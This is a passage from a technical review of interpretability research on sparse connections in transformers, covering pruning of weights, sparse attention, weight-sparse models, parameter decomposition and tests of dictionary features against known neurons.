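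A weight's helpfulness is the average change in the model's loss when that weight is removed. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token, so lower is better. A weight is helpful if removing it raises the loss and harmful if removing it lowers the loss.

### From "IN" to "utions"

The word "ACETYLCHOLINE" shows why the two scores are needed. After "ACETYLCHOL" and "IN", the model predicts "E". But the largest direct weight from the token "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

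The effect of removing this weight can be worked out exactly. When a weight to token j is removed, the loss at that position changes by

log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + (sw if j is the right token, otherwise 0)

Since "utions" is never the right token after "IN", only the first term remains, and it is negative for any positive weight. Removing the weight therefore always lowers the loss, if only slightly. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths make "utions" very unlikely. When the researchers ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, both plausible continuations.

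This is good evidence that trained transformers contain interference weights. Both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so the connection can't be the result of a badly chosen dictionary feature.

Large weights are sometimes informative. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, as expected. A feature for line breaks in code was more confusing. Its largest positive inputs came from token positions, but position also reached it through attention with the opposite effect, so the two paths nearly cancelled even though each looked important alone. The weights that mattered most were negative ones from spaces and similar tokens, which stopped the feature from activating in the wrong place.

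### How many connections are left?

Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights first and measured the loss on new text. The complete model's loss was 3.38 nats (natural-log units) per token, compared with 8.32 for random guessing.

| Weights kept | Number kept | Rise in loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

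Discarding 70% of the weights removes about 0.2% of what the model has learned, so most of the weights are close to useless. But the remaining 30% is 34 times the number of original parameters. With only 1% of the weights, roughly the original number of parameters, the model did much worse.

A better score might allow more pruning, so the researchers also estimated helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens. On average, 47.6% of the weights were helpful, 12.7% had no effect, and the rest were harmful. Tens of percent of the weights had a helpful effect statistically distinguishable from zero, which still means tens of millions of connections in a one-layer model. This is stronger evidence of a dense model than the 47.6% figure, because weights with no real function would also appear helpful about half the time.

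More encouragingly, an estimated 2.43% of the weights carry 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% carry 99%. The 2.43% would be about 8 million weights, nearly three times as many as the original model has parameters. If most of those weights were easy to interpret, the expanded model could be an improvement on the original.

However, the 2.43% estimate depends on fewer than 200 of the sampled weights, and nobody has tested a model that contains only the most helpful ones. Each helpfulness score measures the effect of removing one weight while keeping all the others. Scaled up to the whole model, these separate effects total about 5.7 nats, compared with 4.9 nats for the combined effect of all the weights. The two numbers are surprisingly close, but a few large weights dominate the estimate, and interactions of opposite signs could cancel.

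Turner and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle to sparsity is the units rather than the scores. If any of 500 adjectives can come before any of 500 nouns, connecting the tokens directly takes 250,000 weights. Using one unit for "adjective" that feeds one unit for "noun" takes about 1,000. Their transcoder also has several features with more than one meaning, so a better dictionary might give a sparser result with the same method.

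### The Local Interaction Basis

An earlier attempt to find better units was the Local Interaction Basis, which Bushnaq and colleagues tested in 2024. It chooses new directions for each layer's activations in two stages:

1. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the activations vary. The method drops directions with almost no variation and rescales the rest to vary equally.
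2. Working backwards from the last layer, the method computes the Jacobian, a matrix of how strongly each direction in one layer affects each direction in the next, for every input in the dataset. It stacks these matrices and applies singular value decomposition. This yields directions ordered by their effect on the next layer, and the method drops those with almost none.

The best directions differ between inputs, so the result is only a plausible guess at the sparsest basis for the whole dataset. The researchers used integrated gradients to measure the strength of each connection, then removed as many weak connections as they could without harming the model. They compared the result with principal component analysis alone.

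In all five small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, the new basis needed fewer connections across the attention layer, but it needed fewer across the MLP layer in only three. It worked best in small image classifiers, where 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to preserve accuracy. In each layer of these classifiers, a single direction in the basis separated animals from vehicles. Setting one such direction to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. This shows that the classifier uses that direction, but it doesn't make the classifier better, because the correction gives it part of the answer.

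In GPT-2 small, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the connections between two layers in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, though the new basis was slightly sparser in some layers. If a layer has 768 directions, keeping 5% to 20% of the connections leaves each direction with roughly 40 to 150 inputs. The first four directions encoded token position, but most of the others they examined had no clear meaning. In TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model, the new basis was consistently sparser, perhaps because the researchers could use more data to compute it.

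Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method failed on language models because it allows no more features than dimensions. An obvious next step was to look for sparse connections between the features of larger dictionaries.

### Training features to have few connections

*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, a preliminary study posted online, learns sparse connections together with the features. Each virtual weight has an on/off switch, and training penalises every switch that is on. The switches are the same for all inputs, so two features are either always connected or never. Negative weights can remain, which avoids ERA's problem with inhibition.

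Each training step runs the dictionaries twice, once on the original model's activations and once with each feature receiving input only through its permitted connections. Training rewards accurate reconstruction in both runs and agreement between them, which discourages the sparse version from solving the task in a completely different way. The sparse run still copies its attention patterns from the original model, so it doesn't explain how those patterns arise.

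The author tested the method on Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. Reconstruction improved with more connections but remained poor even with all the switches on, partly because errors accumulated from layer to layer. Many features also never activated. Standard dictionaries trained the same way had a similar problem, so sparse connections can't be the only cause.

Many of the remaining connections seemed sensible. One feature, for capitalised words after "of", still had 169 incoming connections, most of them from features for the word "of" in different contexts. The author expects clear gains in interpretability only for features with fewer than about 20 connections. The author also did not check whether the results were better than those from looking at the largest virtual weights of ordinary dictionaries.

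The 169 connections suggest a conflict between sparse activations and sparse connections. Dictionary training rewards having few features active at once, which favours narrow features such as "elephant" and "lizard". A later feature that responds to any animal then needs a separate connection to each of these, but would need only one connection to a general "animal" feature. Including both the broad and the narrow features doesn't easily solve this. As Lucius Bushnaq has argued, the model may use both kinds of direction, but a dictionary that activates "animal" and "elephant" together double-counts the directions they share and reconstructs the activations badly.

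An alternative is to require few connections on each token but let them vary between tokens. Jacobian sparse autoencoders (Farnik et al., 2025) do this for a single MLP block by penalising the derivatives of its output features with respect to its input features. This is easier to achieve because a feature can depend on "elephant" in one sentence and "lizard" in the next. But the connections are then sparse only on individual inputs, as in attribution graphs, so the full list across all prompts could still be very long.

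## Can sparse interactions be trained in or recovered from the weights?

Besides learning dictionary features, researchers have tried two other ways to get sparse interactions. One is to train a model whose parts have few connections, or to retrain an existing model until its parts exchange less information. The other is to leave a dense model as it is and split its weights into pieces, only a few of which are needed for any given input.

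### Holding most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to the entire residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers to predict Python code while keeping most weights at zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually kept fewer weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

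A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many other neurons, so training favors solutions in which each concept has its own neuron or channel. A channel is one of the numbers in the residual stream or in a head's query, key or value vectors.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They found the circuit for each task by pruning:

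1. They gave every node an on/off switch. A node here is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a residual channel at the point where a block reads from it or writes to it.
2. They replaced the activation of every node that was off with its average over the training data.
3. They adjusted the switches, but not the weights, to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes that were on.
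4. They kept the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

An edge is a nonzero weight between two of the remaining nodes. At equal task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted code about as well. Part of this difference comes from measuring size in edges, because any given set of nodes has many more nonzero weights between them in a dense model. But the circuits were also necessary, since the full model did much worse on the task when Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit's nodes.

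### How one circuit closes a string

The circuit for the quotation mark task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

- At the opening quotation mark, the first MLP block writes to two channels. One is a detector, which is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is a classifier, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- At the end of the string, a later attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query is constant, so it attends to wherever the detector is active. It copies the classifier's value from there, and this raises the logit of the matching mark.

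The circuit has few connections, but its effects are not additive. The detector sets the attention weight and the classifier sets the value, so the two interact like an AND. Without the detector, the head would spread its attention over the whole text, which would shrink the classifier's signal to a twentieth in a text of 20 tokens. Without the classifier, the head would have nothing useful to copy. The circuit is still easy to follow because it contains only one such interaction.

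The circuit's two neurons, one query-key channel and one value channel have 41 edges in the full model, and this task uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could understand the circuit from the weights alone, without choosing a task first.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The model should therefore fail on long nested lists, and even the unpruned model does. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than a low loss, because the researchers predicted an unexpected mistake on prompts unlike those they used to find the circuit.

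The bracket circuit would be much harder to find from the weights alone. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the simplified description leaves out 59 further nodes with another 1,217 edges.

### The cost of sparse weights

Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives smaller circuits and better predictions. However, Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

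Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large blocks of numbers at once, and they can't efficiently skip zeros scattered through a block. Gao and colleagues expect better software to close only part of the gap, so they consider it infeasible to train leading models this way.

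### When pruning builds a circuit

Pruning can find a circuit that solves a task in a way the full model doesn't. Jacob Drori showed this in February 2026, in a replication with models trained on short English stories. Drori tested three tasks: matching "he" or "she" to a name, a simplified version of IOI, and predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop. As in the original study, sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense model, although only two sparse models did on the third task.

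Drori then changed the pronoun task so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The model had no reason to learn this nonsense task. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring. But a researcher who didn't know the task was nonsense could easily mistake a 30-node circuit for a discovery.

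The circuits for the real tasks had problems too:

- In the full model, one head attends strongly to the name when choosing a pronoun. In the pruned model, the same head attends equally to every token. It still works because the only value channels left are ones that respond to names and almost nothing else.
- Some nodes changed their role. One node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names after pruning. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model.
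- Many circuits failed where the model succeeds. In the simplified IOI task, the pronoun has to match the first of two names. The prompts used for pruning always contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori pruned one model 100 times with different random starting values and data order, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender, while the full model gave it 81% on average.

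Normalisation makes it easier for a small circuit to succeed, because pruning shrinks the residual stream and the remaining nodes then have more effect, as in self-repair. If the final divisor falls from 100 to 10, two nodes that favour the right answer can have the same effect as 20 in the full model. When Drori held the divisors at their full-model values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These circuits did better on names of the same gender in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so holding the divisors fixed isn't a complete solution.

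Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than replacing them with their averages, as the original study did. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the one for the pronoun task would have had around 100 nodes. The replication therefore doesn't show how often the original circuits are wrong. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits don't pass a stricter test, in which every supposedly irrelevant node can take any value it has on other text.

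Drori blames the pruning method and says the results are weak evidence about whether sparse training is promising. That seems right, since the zeros are part of the model regardless of any later search. But the evidence that sparse models have smaller circuits also comes from pruning, so researchers need to repeat the comparison with a more faithful method.

Researchers who work on parameter decomposition (explained below) replied that the problem is completely deleting every node outside the circuit. Suppose two of those nodes add +2 and −2 to a logit. Deleting both changes nothing, and a search over thousands of nodes can exploit many such combinations to produce the result it is optimized for. Deleting a random selection of the outside nodes would expose this, because half the time only one of the two would disappear. Deleting the most damaging selection (adversarial deletion) would be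 an even harder test. The same researchers expect that either test would also make it unnecessary to hold the divisors fixed. Many of the circuits that Drori found would probably have failed under random or adversarial deletion, but the replication did not include either test.

### Can a single weight be explained?

Individual weights can also be tested without pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description can predict, across all of a model's training text, when a weight matters. They set one nonzero weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate descriptions as short computer programs. For one weight, the program checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

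A good description must include the places where the weight matters and exclude the rest. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the description applies reduces this increase to 0.0001, that recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it only everywhere else reduces the increase to 0.0008, that recovers 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens.

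The next table shows the share of sampled nonzero MLP weights that passed. The last column counts only weights that passed reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text, reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Testing on new text eliminated almost all the apparent successes in the dense models. Pass rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed reliably.

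These are rates per weight. Drori's dense model has about 50 times as many nonzero weights as its sparse counterpart, so it may well contain more explainable weights in total. The sparse model's advantage is that a larger share of its nonzero weights can be explained, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each of the two sparse models still lack a reliable description.

Some of the remaining weights may have roles that the programs can't express, because nearly all the programs use only a few neighbouring tokens. Even a successful description covers only when a weight matters, not what it does. But it can give more detail than a label for a whole neuron. One neuron in the model from Gao and colleagues responds to numbers, and several of its nine input weights have separate descriptions for numbers with one, two or three digits.

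### Making attention sparse after training

Training a sparse model from the beginning is expensive, so Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started with finished models and made only their attention sparse. They gave every attention head a gate for each pair of token positions. If q is the query at one position and k is the key at another, the gate is open with probability

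1 / (1 + e^(−q·k))

A closed gate blocks all information from that position. Further training then minimises

expected number of open gates + λ × (loss − target)

The method raises λ when the loss is above the target and lowers it when the loss is below. It therefore keeps closing gates until the model's predictions begin to get worse.

GPT-2 small ended up with 0.22% of its attention links open, and the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-7B with 0.44%. On a 64-token text, a head has 2,080 possible links, so 0.22% is about five links. The loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to a target of 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 for OLMo. The sparse version of OLMo kept most of its ability on standard benchmarks.

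The sparse models also had smaller circuits. Draye and colleagues ranked heads and links by the effect of patching each one separately, then counted how many they needed to account for 90% of the logit difference. Depending on the task, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. For GPT-2 copying a sequence of letters, the number of heads fell from 61 to 9. Like all single-component scores, these rankings may miss backups, so they don't guarantee that each circuit is as small as possible.

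Sparse attention also helps explain why a head attends to a particular token, which attribution graphs normally don't show. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the graph connects features for "large" to the answer "small". In the sparse model, five heads carry 80% of this connection, compared with more than forty in the original. With so few heads, the researchers could trace the heads' attention back to features for "large" and "opposite". Calculating which heads carry the connections in a graph took minutes instead of hours.

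Some interactions through attention remain, however. The gates act after softmax has divided the attention, so a token behind a closed gate still takes a share that would otherwise go to other tokens. Raising this token's score can therefore weaken an open link elsewhere in the same head, even though no information passes from the token itself.

The sparse model preserves the original's behaviour much better than its mechanisms. On the IOI and Greater-Than tasks, the most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2 overlapped by about 40% to 50%. The strongest attention links in matching heads overlapped by only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. The sparse model also stopped using the start of the text as an attention sink in its later layers. Draye and colleagues say that the new circuits are not pruned versions of the old ones. They regard this reorganisation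 as the purpose of the method, but it means that a circuit found in the sparse model is at best a hypothesis about the original.

### Splitting the weights of a dense model

Parameter decomposition leaves the model unchanged and looks for sparsity in how it uses its weights. The latest version is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied to a complete language model. It writes each weight matrix as a sum:

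W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece measures how far the input points in direction v and adds a proportional amount of direction u to the output. Δ is whatever the pieces don't capture. For example, a piece with v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 2) adds twice the first input number to the second output number. If the input is (0, 5), the piece adds nothing, so removing it doesn't change the output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can also separate mechanisms that overlap in superposition.

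A separate network estimates how necessary each piece is at each token, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (essential). If this value is g, the piece can be multiplied by any number between g and 1. Essential pieces therefore stay intact, while unneeded ones can shrink by any amount or vanish. Training adjusts the pieces and the network together, with five aims:

- The model's predictions should stay the same when the method shrinks unneeded pieces at random.
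- They should also stay the same when it chooses the amounts to do as much damage as possible.
- As few pieces as possible should be needed at each token.
- Each piece should be needed at few tokens, which encourages pieces with two unrelated jobs to split.
- Δ should be small.

The second aim is the adversarial part. Random deletion catches more cancelling effects than deleting all the unneeded pieces together, but it can still miss a lot. Suppose 500 pieces each add 0.01 to a logit and another 500 each subtract 0.01. Deleting all 1,000 changes nothing. Deleting each with probability one half typically changes the logit by about 0.16. An adversary that deletes only the 500 positive pieces lowers it by 5.

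Under this requirement, removing any set S of unneeded pieces leaves the output unchanged, so d(S) = 0 for every such S. By the Möbius formula, all interactions among the unneeded pieces are then zero, whatever their order. But the requirement doesn't limit interactions among the needed pieces.

When either of two pieces can produce the output, the method also has to choose which one to mark as needed. It only has to mark one, because the output then survives with or without the other. The unmarked piece will look irrelevant, although it would take over if the marked one failed.

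### How complete is the decomposition?

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on ordinary text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, the model needed 205 pieces at each token, or about 8.5 per matrix.

The table shows how well the pieces, without the remainder Δ, reproduce the model. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

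| Pieces used | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces marked as needed at all | 2.94 | 11.8% |

Together, the pieces capture most of what the model has learned. The 205 needed pieces do much worse on their own. Shrinking the others by random amounts does less harm than removing them, partly because it leaves half of each one on average.

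The decomposition also fails when an adversary searches long enough for damaging combinations of the supposedly unneeded pieces. The KL divergence between the decomposed model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search, 3.84 after 80, and 25.3 after 160. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues report a divergence of about 67 when all the model's weight matrices are set to zero. Complete resistance may not be desirable, because a strong enough adversary can exploit random noise and break even a correct explanation, but it isn't obvious how much resistance is enough.

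When each method was trained on its usual objective, VPD needed fewer active parts than transcoders to reproduce the MLP blocks equally well. That advantage disappeared when both were trained on the same objective, though VPD performed better when the test differed from the training.

VPD can divide attention layers as well as MLP blocks, which is an advantage that is easier to demonstrate. Its pieces usually span several heads, so it can describe a single operation spread over many heads. For example, one query piece responds to some forms of verbs such as "is" and interacts with two particular key pieces. Together with one of these, it detects "it" followed by such a verb. The researchers also changed how the model predicts emoticons by editing its weights by hand, a first sign that the pieces could be useful for precise edits.

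Some pieces still had two unrelated functions, depending on whether the input pointed along v or in the opposite direction. A set of 205 pieces can form 20,910 pairs, so a short list of the pieces needed at one token doesn't guarantee a short account of how they work together.

### Testing dictionaries on known units

In most language models, nobody knows what the correct units are, so researchers can't check directly whether a dictionary has found them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, made this check possible by training a five-layer model on simple children's stories and keeping only the most active neurons in each MLP block at each token. Their main model keeps eight of the 8,192 neurons in each block, so the block's output is a sum of at most eight known vectors, one for each active neuron.

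The neurons were much easier to interpret than those in a dense model with similar loss. A language model described each neuron from examples, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on other text. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the dense model and 50% for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits on 15 individual prompts. In 14 of them, 50 neurons or fewer could reproduce at least 95% of the probability of the right word, and the median was 12. Small circuits are partly built into this design, since at most 40 MLP neurons can be active at each token. The researchers also searched for sets of neurons that work when all others are set to zero, so the concerns about pruning apply here too.

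Korznikov and colleagues used the model's known neurons to compare sparse autoencoders with transcoders. They trained one of each on the middle layer, with 8,192 features and eight active at a time, matching the real neurons. For each neuron, they found the learned feature with the most similar output direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder, where 1 is a perfect match.

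This is good evidence for preferring transcoders when the aim is to recover what an MLP block computes. The transcoder has the same structure as the sparse block, which could give it an unfair advantage, but it remained clearly better when a different number of active features, or a different rule for choosing them, meant the structures no longer matched.

Neither method came close to recovering most neurons exactly, even with the right number of features, the right number active and an output that really is sparse. A cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and 0.465 to about 62 degrees. Both scores are well above chance, since the best match among 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would have a similarity of about 0.24. The sparse autoencoder still reconstructed the block's output with an error of only 3.8%, so low reconstruction error is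 weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right units.

We can know the neurons and still miss some of the interactions between them. Only the eight most active neurons are kept, so raising one neuron's activation can push another out of the group, much as raising one token's score in a softmax lowers the probabilities of the others.

### Do findings in sparse models apply to dense ones?

A sparse model can suggest how a dense model might solve a task, but similar behaviour is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models have trouble with largely the same tokens, but this could be because some tokens are hard to predict by any method. The bracket circuit offers better evidence. Dense models of similar ability also fail on long nested lists, and averaging a bracket signal over the text would explain this specific and unexpected mistake. Other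 mechanisms could also weaken with length, so researchers would have to find the averaging head in a dense model to be sure.

Gao and colleagues also tried to link a sparse model directly to an existing dense one by training the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two. The sparse model and bridges were trained to give the right predictions when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other. The researchers then changed the sparse model's classifier channel from indicating a double quotation mark to indicating a single one. When they translated this change into the dense model, it became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment with a channel for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect.

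These experiments show that the bridges can find directions in the dense model that affect the right behaviour. They don't show that the dense model uses the sparse model's circuit to compute those directions, and they cover only two hand-picked channels. A stronger test would translate every step of the string circuit and check whether blocking one step in the dense model changes the next as the sparse circuit predicts.

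An experiment with the children's-story model suggests why a single neuron in a dense model may not correspond to a single neuron in a sparse one. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense block with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse block with 8,192. Each sparse neuron was represented mainly by about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron mixed signals for body parts, verbs and expressions of time. The superposition hypothesis predicts this kind of mixing. But the dense block learned by copying a sparse one, so the experiment doesn't establish that ordinary dense models are compressed versions of sparse models.

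Sparser weights do not always make a computation simpler. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning an image-recognition transformer made its weights, but not its computation, more modular.

Parameter decomposition doesn't require transferring findings from one model to another, because its pieces and the remainder add up exactly to the dense model's own weights. But many different sets of pieces add up to the same weights, and training selects one in which few pieces seem necessary at each token. The evidence that this set reflects how the model works comes mainly from the ablation tests, which the current decomposition passes only against a weak adversary.
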